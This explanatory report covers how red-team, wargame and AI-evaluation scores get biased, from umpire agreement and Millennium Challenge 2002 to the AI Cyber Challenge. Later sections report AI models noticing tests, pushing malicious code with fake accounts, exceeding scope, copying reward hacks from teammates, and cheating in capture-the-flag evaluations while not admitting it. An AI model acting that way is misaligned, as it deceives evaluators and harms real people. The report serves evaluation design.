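The correction matters most when nearly all attacks fail, as they may against a well-defended AI assistant. If two umpires each call five attacks out of 100 successful, but never the same five, they agree on 90 cases, all of them failures, and kappa is −0.05. Neither the percentage nor kappa is enough alone, so a report should give all four numbers in the table. For grades such as the 0–12 marks in Locked Shields, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 6 and 7 as less serious than one between 0 and 12.

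Dice can make umpires who agree appear to disagree. Two umpires who both give an attack a 60% chance of success, but roll separately, will reach the same outcome only 52% of the time. To remove the effect of luck, an organiser can compare the probabilities the umpires assign or apply the same roll to both. With a shared roll, the outcomes differ only if the number falls between the two umpires' thresholds, which happens on 15% of rolls if they put the chance at 60% and 75%.

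High agreement doesn't make the rulings correct, since umpires with the same training may make the same mistakes. Evaluators need cases with a known answer, such as payments that the company can look up in its bank ledger, to estimate how often an umpire is wrong and adjust the score for it.

### Language models as umpires

Human umpires remember their first ruling, which makes it hard to test whether they would give it again. An organiser can have a language model rule on the same action repeatedly, with no memory of its earlier rulings. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) uses such models to automate the kind of game that rigid rules handle worst, in which players can try anything they think of.

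Epstein tested how consistent umpires are, using 378 scripted actions from nine games about an incident in which AI agents broke into a company's servers. Each player states the odds that an action will succeed, and the umpire turns them into a number that a 20-sided die has to reach. Epstein kept the original rolls and had Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rule again. In the semi-rigid version, the model could adjust the number from the rule book. In the free version, it received the same information but set the number itself. The last column below is calculated from Epstein's figures, assuming that each model passed the same share of actions in its repeat runs as in its first.

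| Umpire | Method | Outcomes changed on a repeat run | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 5 | Semi-rigid | 2.9% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Semi-rigid | 6.1% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Free | 13.5% | 0.70 |
| Opus 5 | Free | 15.9% | 0.59 |

The kappas somewhat overstate how far the rulings agree, because a very high or very low roll gives the same outcome under almost any ruling. The difference between the methods is still clear. No game reversed the pattern for either model, although three of the nine were tied for Gemini. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. An organiser who wants consistent rulings should therefore focus on the method before the choice of model.

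A panel of four models changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 under the rule book to 279. Such changes matter more for conclusions that rest on fewer rulings. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 190 rulings, and it held in all nine games in every run except one, where it held in eight. Another rested on 15, and the number of games in which it held changed every time Epstein ran a model again.

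The models' answers did not help identify which rulings were fragile. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The panel also did not depart from the rule book more often when its members disagreed more. An organiser who sends a human expert only the cases with visible disagreement could therefore miss many fragile rulings.

A bad rule can also be consistent. Epstein's rule book always produces the same answer, so its kappa against itself would be perfect. But it starts with the player's own estimate of success, then raises it if the player lists more arguments for the action than against it. The players' estimates averaged 58.5%, and the average after applying the rule book was 74.3%. Nobody knows whether 74.3% is too generous, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human umpires have ruled on the same actions.

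*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports a more favourable comparison with people, with "89 percent inter-rater reliability" between its model and human umpires. If that means they agreed on 89% of rulings, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often actions succeed, because kappa would be 0.78 in a game where half of them do but only 0.39 in one where nine in ten do.

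Data on how far human umpires agree with one another are harder to find. The proceedings of the Naval War College forum describe umpires' disagreements at length but never give a rate. Epstein found no earlier study that compared the wargaming methods while holding everything else constant, so it is unclear whether a model that changes 14–16% of its free rulings is less consistent than an experienced officer.

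A company can limit the problem by using umpires only for questions it cannot answer from its records. Suppose the red team in the payments exercise makes 200 attacks and gets credit for six thefts. Four appear in the bank ledger. In the other two, the assistant only prepared the payment, and an umpire ruled that a clerk would have approved it. The success rate is 3% if the umpire was right about both and 2% if wrong about both, and the company can report that range without deciding whether the umpire was right.

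## How scenarios, rules and instructions bias the result

An umpire can rule only on actions the teams take. Before the teams act, the organisers choose the scenario, decide what each team may do, and write the red team's instructions. Any of these choices can change the result more than a biased umpire would, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot detect them.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

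The best-documented example is Millennium Challenge 2002, in which controllers refloated sunken ships. US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002, with about 13,500 people at nine live and 17 simulation sites, to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning a conflict in weeks instead of months. In the scenario, set in 2007, US forces in the Persian Gulf faced a renegade commander who held more than half of a Middle Eastern country.

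In Millennium Challenge 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a red team of 90 against a blue team of 350. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, had announced that the exercise would be "free play" and that the red team could win. On 12 August Van Riper signed a secret memo arguing that it had been neither free nor fair, and the Defense Department released a redacted version in 2024. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) judged how much each limit on the red team would impair an assessment of the concept.

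The fighting began after Blue's fleet entered the Gulf and issued an ultimatum. Van Riper expected an attack whatever Red replied, so Red struck first. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), Red fired missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives attacked the fleet. Red had sent its most sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights to signal pilots, which left Blue little radio traffic to intercept.

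A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare then examined the simulated hits and judged the damage to each ship. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, puts the loss at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. The control group, this exercise's white team, ruled that Blue had lost only four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group based its numbers on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". He adds that the rulings differed from the simulation's results throughout the exercise, including for air and land forces.

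The naval officer also corrected for a simulation fault that had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down Red's air-launched missiles. Ignoring every hit by these missiles, the most generous correction possible, saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

The control group also stopped the red team from carrying out many of its plans. The table lists the main limits, the organisers' reasons as Van Riper reports them, and his rating of their effect on the assessment.

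| Limit on the red team | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No mines or missile attacks in the 17 days before play, while US forces moved into the Gulf | Blue could not revise its orders during that time | Moderate |
| No attempt, on the first two days, to obscure who controlled Red's forces | The officials playing Blue's civilian agencies had other duties | Significant |
| No major attacks from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., except in response to Blue | Too few Blue staff and simulation operators | Significant |
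| No shooting down of a civilian aircraft on charter to the US military | The computer running the deployment schedule was short of memory | Moderate to significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, too secret a subject for the exercise | Significant |
| No independent red commander from 29 July | Blue had not created the conditions for its landings | Very significant |

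A shortage of computer memory would be unlikely to stop a real enemy from attacking an aircraft, but that restriction was at least fixed. The night rules changed on 28 July and again on 29 July, when the control group allowed Blue, but not Red, to start fighting on land at night. Van Riper complains of "three changes of rules in as many days", although the memo describes only two revisions of the original rule. He thought the confusion had a minimal effect, and recommended ignoring all results of night fighting.

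The takeover on 29 July mattered far more. The exercise director began sending orders to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The simulation's operators received a message that day with instructions to switch on Red's air-defence radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes", then turn the remaining systems off if the strikes didn't work. Zenko adds that the red team could not fire on Blue's transport aircraft during the landings. Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

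The control group eventually scripted whole events. On 5 August, Blue's planners found that they could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, so the group had Red's troops surrender on two of them. Blue's intelligence systems also failed to find Red's commander in the simulation. From 5 August, the group gave Blue the commander's location daily, until a planned raid killed the character on 9 August. It would therefore be wrong to credit Blue's intelligence with the raid's success.

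### Good reasons and a scripted ending

At a press briefing a month later, the organisers explained that Congress had required them to combine live forces with simulation (Kernan and Cash, 2002, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*). The live troops needed transport aircraft that were available for only 36 hours. Kernan said that in a real war, a commander whose landing zone was full of chemical agents would wait or land elsewhere. The exercise allowed neither, so Red could not use the chemicals.

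Kernan also had reasons to doubt that the fleet's destruction was realistic. The simulation copied the positions of the real ships, which had to stay in training lanes close to the coast. This put Blue's simulated fleet within sight of the shore, when the Navy would normally have kept it beyond the horizon. Operators had also switched off the software for the ships' defences because it had started attacking civilian ships and aircraft.

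Nineteen ships was therefore probably too high an estimate of Blue's losses, but four is no better if Van Riper is right that the control group set that figure by working backwards from the ships it needed. A proper correction would have moved the fleet back over the horizon, restored its defences, and repeated the attack several times. None of these accounts describes such a rerun, so Blue's expected loss remains unknown.

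Artificial rules also gave the red team some advantages. The live units followed a timetable, and Kernan said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", which a real defender would have had to guess.

More broadly, Kernan argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as a contest. The organisers forced Blue into a risky raid, for example, because they cared more about how quickly its commanders could gather intelligence and plan than about whether the raid succeeded. Dean Cash, the general in charge of experiments, said the surprise attack had also taught them something. Blue's commander had sensed it coming but the staff had not, despite having a new intelligence process meant to reveal such plans. That finding is useful regardless of who won the rest of the war.

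The same defence cannot justify the claim that the concept would defeat a real enemy. Cash said he wanted concepts to fail so that his staff could learn why. Yet the analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejecting it.

At the briefing, Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. But in its own final report, which stayed out of public view for years, the command conceded that the control group restricted free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting guaranteed a Blue victory, according to a passage Zenko quotes. This admission is stronger evidence than Van Riper's memo, because Van Riper already doubted the concept and saw little of Blue's side.

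The summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". That may be true compared with the previous year's exercise, in which controllers told Red's commander, Van Riper, that Blue had destroyed all 21 of Red's buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never found out where they were. The command then told Congress that the earlier exercise had supported its ideas.

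Zenko considers many of the problems inevitable, given what Congress had ordered. Refloating the ships is the easiest part to defend, because thousands of troops were waiting and sending them home would have wasted their training. But a good reason for a restriction doesn't make the resulting score any more accurate. The organisers could have reported the first battle as one result, with its known faults, and everything after it as a demonstration.

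### What attackers are told to look for

Organisers of AI red teaming can shift the result before the exercise starts, often without meaning to, through the instructions they give the attackers.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and the time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some organisers asked for any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and listed its subtypes. Two exercises could test the same system for the same harm but give attackers almost entirely different instructions.

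The researchers then tested how much this matters. They took five real sets of instructions, written for human red teams by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A language model rewrote each set for every combination of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The least detailed sets named only the kind of harm, while the most detailed named a specific case, such as a recipe for a particular poison.

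An AI attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, produced 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically. Each attack went to five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored the replies out of ten, and six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.217 with, 0.144 without | Observational |
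| Definitions of harm | 0.151 with, 0.187 without | Observational |
| Length | 0.180 short, 0.149 medium, 0.192 long | Observational |
| Detail about the harm | 0.183 low, 0.161 medium, 0.173 high | Experimental |

In the first row, attackers with examples succeeded about 1.5 times as often as those without, but the examples may not be the cause. Each template either came with examples or didn't, so no template was tested both ways, and the same goes for definitions. The averages suggest that two of the five templates had examples, so anything else that sets those two apart from the other three could explain the difference. Thousands of extra attacks wouldn't rule this out, because there would still be only five templates.

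Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition of harm may prompt a refusal. This is plausible, but an experiment would test it much better by giving attackers the same template with and without its examples.

The evidence on detail is firmer because the researchers set the level themselves. The effect of detail depended on the type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 0.146 at the lowest level of detail to 0.125 at the highest. For psychological harm, it fell from 0.207 at the lowest level to 0.160 at the middle level, then rose to 0.227 at the highest.

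GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, resisted specific requests for physical harm particularly well. Attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they named a specific case. A developer who tested only the specific case would report a much safer model. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things, because an attacker who may choose any physical harm can look for an easy one. Readers therefore need to see the instructions to interpret either rate.

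Feffer and colleagues also compared the influence of these choices with that of the target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.24, and a typical change in the target model multiplied them by 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeed at first, roughly the average here, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model, but with only three kinds of harm and five models, the two multipliers are too imprecise to rank.

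The effects are also small compared with everything else that determines whether an attack works. The features of the instructions, the kind of harm, the template and the target model together explained only about 10% of the variation in the results.

The attackers in this experiment were all AI models, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with people. The patterns are probably not a quirk of GLM-4.7-Flash, because they recurred when a stronger, unnamed model wrote the attacks and again when the same model was the target. But language models are known to react to trivial changes in wording, so human attackers might behave differently, for example by ignoring the length of their instructions while still copying an example closely.

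A red team testing the payments assistant could easily have different success rates when told to "make the assistant misbehave" and when told to "get a payment sent to an account you control". Under the first instruction, rude replies and leaked invoices count as successes, though they are easier to obtain and irrelevant to fraud. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers publish the instructions with the results, or describe their main features if the full text could help criminals. They also point out that an exercise cannot rule out a harm that participants were not instructed to look for.

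### When the system notices the test

An AI system, like a person, may behave differently if it can tell that it is in an exercise. The assistant might be able to tell because every supplier is new, the company's inbox contains nothing from before last Tuesday, or the invoices come from an address used in published tests. If it then treats e-mails more cautiously than usual, the exercise will overstate its robustness.

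Suppose the assistant pays 1% of fraudulent invoices when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 60% of trials, the measured rate will be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%, about half the 5% to expect in real use.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests showed its Mythos Preview model privately considering whether it was being tested. The share was higher in some of the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those in which the model could resist being shut down. The 29% cannot be used as the 60% in the example above, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is or acting on that belief.

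An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that the bias can also work in the opposite direction. AISI had given Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, along with real internet access. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

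AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. A model that believes nothing is real can act more recklessly, and a test would then overstate how often it attacks people in ordinary use.

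The researchers did not accept that as a full explanation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the original incident, after all, the model was wrong about what was real. If a payments assistant wrongly decides that the bank is simulated and sends money to a stranger, real money is lost.

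Good behaviour deserves more caution, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In the follow-up tests, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. Evaluators could test this by running the same scenario with more and fewer clues that it is artificial. If behaviour worsens as the clues are removed, awareness is at least partly responsible.

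Dropping the trials in which a model mentions a test would not fully correct for its awareness of being tested, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The trials that arouse suspicion may also be those with the crudest attacks, which would have failed anyway.

A better approach is to check the scenario before using it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real deployment. A company could check its own scenario by mixing logs from the exercise with logs from ordinary working days and asking the assistant, or another model, to sort them. If the model does no better than chance, the scenario has no obvious giveaways for that model. A newer model may still find some, so the company would have to repeat the check with each upgrade.

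Even realistic tests differ from real use in some ways. AISI reports that it found no research sabotage by three Anthropic models in that case study, but warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. This is one reason it plans to cover more scenarios.

The AISI incident also shows how much a rate depends on a test's permissions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. AISI had enabled internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Both settings had a purpose in a test of hacking ability, but they make 21% a poor estimate of how often customers would see this behavior with those safeguards on.

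### Designing the exercise so that others can interpret it

Organisers should fix the rules before the exercise and publish them no later than the results. The rules should cover the teams' instructions and permissions, the hours of play, the systems that are out of bounds, and the conditions for pausing or resetting. For an AI system, they should also give the exact version, its safeguards and its access to tools. If a rule has to change during the exercise, the simplest solution is to end the current score and start a new one, so that nobody adds together results obtained under different rules.

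Exercises that mix live work with free competition need particular care. Kernan said he would prefer to explore new concepts mainly in simulation, where organisers can stop, change and repeat a battle without wasting troops' time. A company could likewise let its red team attack a copy of the payments assistant without restrictions, then rehearse the response with its real bank on a fixed script. Only the unrestricted attack would count towards robustness.

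Someone should also log every intervention as it happens, as they would when an umpire is overruled, and note who ordered it. Much of what outsiders know about Millennium Challenge comes from the record Van Riper kept, and his memo is most useful where it gives both the naval officer's judgement on each ship and the control group's ruling. The losing side shouldn't have to keep this log, because Blue's commanders or a neutral observer would have noticed different interventions.

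The log should include attacks the red team wanted to make but could not. Suppose the red team plans 200 attacks on the payments assistant, and the company's lawyers forbid 40 because they involve impersonating real suppliers. Four of the remaining 160 succeed, a rate of 2.5%. The rate for the original plan would have been 2% if all 40 forbidden attacks had failed and 22% if all had succeeded. The true figure is probably far below 22%, but the company cannot tell from this exercise, and a competent fraudster would try impersonating a supplier. Without a record of the 40, the report would show only the 2.5%.

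Choosing scenarios is a sampling problem. An organiser who picks the ten most interesting scenarios learns only about those ten. To generalise to a wider range, the organiser has to define that range first. For the payments assistant, it might cover who appears to send the e-mail, whether it asks for a new payment or a change of bank details, how large the sum is, what language it uses and when it arrives. The organiser can then test random combinations of these and apply the results only to that range. If the range includes only e-mails in English, the score can't be used to predict how the assistant would handle fraud in Polish.

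The number of scenarios matters as well as the number of attacks. Suppose the assistant has a serious weakness in 10% of the scenarios that organisers could choose from. Ten scenarios drawn at random will include none of the weak ones 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), however many attacks the red team makes in each. With 30 scenarios, that chance falls to about 4%. Organisers with a fixed budget will often learn more from a few attacks in many scenarios than from many attacks in a few. They should also report results for each scenario, because an overall failure rate of 6% could mean occasional failures in every scenario or constant failure in one. The average failure rate in real use also depends on how common each scenario is.

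Some scenarios should stay unseen until the exercise begins. If the developers have practised on all of them, a high score may show only that they prepared well for those scenarios. An organiser can publish the range of scenarios and a few examples, hold back the rest, and report scores for the two groups separately. If the assistant resists 98% of attacks in the published scenarios and 85% in the unseen ones, the 85% is the better guide to how it will handle new attacks. The organiser will need new scenarios for the next round because the developers will have studied the old ones by then.

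## How teams gain points without better security

Even in a well-designed scenario, a team's score can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with security. A team may game the rules by satisfying the scorer without doing what the score is meant to measure. For example, the blue team in the payments exercise might learn to recognise the organisers' test invoices, pay those on time and hold everyone else's. It may also stay within the rules but concentrate on writing excellent incident reports because they earn more points than repairs. Equipment failures can also change scores. If the red team's mail server crashes at noon, the assistant will look more secure all afternoon, although nobody has improved it.

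### Fake services at Locked Shields

The automated checks at Locked Shields test whether each team's services work, and some blue teams have set up fakes to pass them. Pihelgas reports that teams have used tools that answer any request as if real software were running. Others have replaced an entire website with static copies of its pages. The copied site looks normal but has no connection to the database, so a customer could not place an order. Static copies may also improve the attack score, because the red team can't reach the database through them.

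A blue team could also work out which computer runs the checks, let it through the firewall and block everyone else. It would then record perfect uptime and no break-ins, even though real users couldn't reach its services. The organisers therefore disguise the scoring server. It changes its public addresses every 5 to 10 minutes, varies the time between checks, and presents itself as an ordinary Firefox browser. It also queries each service directly, because a team could forge its own status reports.

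To expose static copies, the organisers wrote scripts that behave like customers. In an online shop, a script logs in, puts items in the basket, checks out and confirms that the order appears in the account. A static copy fails this test. But Pihelgas warns that such scripts are hard to debug and can report a working site as broken, so a stricter check may penalise some honest teams.

Teams can also interfere with the human checks, which are a second safeguard. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses et al.) gives the example of a team that passes the automated checks while restricting the access of the people who play ordinary users. The organisers can deduct special points for this if they notice it, and one way to detect it is to compare the two kinds of check. If a team's services pass 99% of the automated checks but users complete only 70% of their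 tasks, the 99% is a poor measure of uptime, because either the team is gaming the automated checks or those checks are too shallow.

### Guards who saw the attack plans

A team can also cheat by learning the scenario in advance. On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which stores enriched uranium, defended the site against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, and the site's manager became suspicious when they won all four. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), an inspection report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found that two guards who took part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before.

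The two guards denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. But the inspectors watched the simulations and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was starting. They concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

The guards might have won all four attacks even without the leak, because the simulations that predicted two losses may have been too pessimistic. The live test was supposed to help settle that question and provide realistic data for the site's security plan, but after the leak it could do neither. Without the earlier prediction, people might have taken four wins out of four as evidence of good security. Organisers of AI exercises could likewise write down the scores they expect beforehand and investigate any that turn out much higher or lower.

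The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, in which guards learned which building and wall the attackers would choose. Some said guards had disabled the sensors that register simulated gunshots by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline. The inspectors found the testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees of Wackenhut, the security contractor, denied leaking secrets. They said guards trained to defend the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, and that a colleague could mistake this for a leak. The evidence of cheating is therefore much stronger for June 2003 than for the earlier tests.

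Wackenhut helped plan the tests its own guards took, and the Department of Energy (DOE) considered the company's performance when setting its fee. The inspectors recommended reconsidering whether one contractor should both help plan the tests and supply the guards. The problem recurred in 2012, when the department inspected Y-12 after a real security breach. Test materials leaked within days of the inspection's start, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

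### AI agents that copy a cheat

Cheating can spread quickly when the players are AI agents that see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by returning the incorrect answer the faulty test required.

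When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it had already been marked as accepted.

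A live scoreboard could spread a scoring exploit through a team of AI defenders. It would also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because 16 agents reporting the same success may all have copied one trick. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

The percentages would not carry over to other exercises, because honest agents had no way to pass, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming. Most of the agents also ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

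AI models also cheat in security tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat in its capture-the-flag challenges. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. When AISI asked about this behaviour, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated those results, though it cannot be certain.

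It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes tests at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, in which agents found online walkthroughs of old hacking contests and sometimes copied the flag. Real attackers can search the internet too, so banning searches would make some tests less realistic. But a company's private network has no published walkthrough, so a score that depends on one is weak evidence of how well the agent would attack that network.

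### Points in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge shows strategy and breakdowns more clearly, because researchers have examined its scores and systems in detail. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 to develop AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored projects based on real open-source software. The projects contained 63 known flaws, most of them planted by the organisers. Each system acted as both red team and blue team, since it looked for inputs that would trigger flaws and also wrote repairs.

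Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe four ways to earn points:

| Submission | What the system provides | Points |
|---|---|---:|
| Proof | An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A repair that keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| Alert review | A judgement on whether an automated warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A link between findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

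The organisers based these weights on how much time a submission would save a software developer, or waste if it was wrong. They also gave a proof, patch or alert review full points if it arrived immediately and half if it arrived at the last minute.

An accuracy multiplier then reduced a team's points on each project according to its accuracy, the share of its submissions that were correct. The reduction was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* is the accuracy.

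Such a mild penalty can make guessing worthwhile. Suppose a system has ten correct patches for a project, each worth one point, and adds ten guesses, only one of which is correct. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 55%, which reduces its points by about 4%. But because it now has 11 correct patches, its score still rises from 10 to about 10.5. A developer might not consider this an improvement, since they would have to reject nine bad patches to get one more good one.

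### How strategy decided second place

Team Atlanta won easily, while Trail of Bits and Theori finished close together. The category scores below already include the accuracy penalty.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proofs | 79.6 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| Patches | 171.0 | 100.9 | 101.6 |
| Alert reviews | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Bundles | 136.2 | 65.1 | 49.8 |
| **Final score** | **392.8** | **219.4** | **210.7** |
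| Points lost to the accuracy penalty | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16.3 |

Without the penalty, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. Only 31.7% of Theori's patches were correct, compared with 79.2% for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues found that most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few projects, probably because of its submission strategy rather than a general weakness at repairing software. Even after the penalty, Theori scored slightly more than Trail of Bits for patches.

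Theori broke no rules, and the penalty worked as the organisers intended. But the two teams' ranking depends on how much a wrong patch matters. A company whose engineers check every suggestion might prefer the system that finds more repairs, while one that installs patches automatically would care much more about accuracy.

Strategy also explains Trail of Bits' low score for alert reviews. The organisers sent out 13 alerts, of which eight were correct and five were false. The Trail of Bits system responded only when it had a proof that matched the alert, so it submitted one review, which was correct, and scored 1.0. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug, which finished sixth, used a language model to judge all 13. It got ten right and scored 9.7, the highest in the category. The difference in scores therefore partly reflects how willing each system was to answer without proof.

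Team Atlanta earned more than a third of its points from bundles, which required little extra skill. A system that writes a patch in response to a proof needs no further analysis to pair the two, and 86% of all bundles were pairs of this kind. Of the eight incorrect bundles, seven failed because the patch was bad and only one because the system had linked the wrong items. The bundle score therefore largely counts good patches a second time. Developers benefit from having the proof and patch together, but the patch results are a more direct measure of how well a system repairs software.

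### Breakdowns during the final

Team Atlanta's final score was almost 80% higher than Trail of Bits'. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept running. Team Atlanta scored in all seven phases of the final. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth.

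A likely cause is Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which appeared in the third phase. Its test programs needed about one terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. The researchers cannot confirm this because the teams uploaded only part of their logs.

Other failures are easier to identify. Lacrosse came last with 9.6 points. Its main scheduling computer ran out of memory and failed, and after that the system's only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. It scored 70.1 for proofs, second only to Team Atlanta, but 14.2 for patches. Even the winner's system silently failed on every project based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

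Whether to count breakdowns depends on the purpose of the score. A hospital that wants to run one of these systems unattended needs to know that it may stop working on the third day. A researcher choosing a method for finding flaws would learn more from a rerun with enough disk space. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high score is some evidence that a design works, but that a low score may reflect weak technology, an outage or a strategic choice. If the red team's tools failed halfway through the payments exercise, the company could report both the score for the full day and the score for the hours when both teams were working.

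### Checking the scoreboard in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell from the competition logs why a system had missed a flaw, so they tested how hard the flaws were. They ran standard methods on each of the 63 flaws in the lab, with resources similar to those in the final. If a standard method solved a flaw that a competing system had missed, the miss was probably not due to a lack of technical ability.

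To find flaws, the researchers used parallel fuzzing, which runs a program on many processors with altered inputs until something goes wrong. Each run used 16 processor cores for up to six hours per test program, and a flaw counted as found if any of three runs triggered it. For repairs, they used MultiRetrieval, a simple AI patching agent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. They gave both tools a working proof of the flaw and the crash report, and two experts checked the patches.

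| Method | Task | Flaws solved, out of 63 |
|---|---|---:|
| Parallel fuzzing | Finding | 34 |
| MultiRetrieval | Repairing | 31 |
| Claude Code | Repairing | 33 |

Each method solved about half of the flaws. The researchers estimate that a system that reliably applied these methods under competition conditions would have ranked in the top three. This estimate supports their explanation of the scores, because Team Atlanta earned many of its points in later phases, when other systems were failing on flaws that standard methods could solve.

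MultiRetrieval repaired one Wireshark flaw in the laboratory. Team Atlanta's system included the same agent, but that was not enough, because the system allowed only 30 minutes per flaw and building Wireshark used up most of that time.

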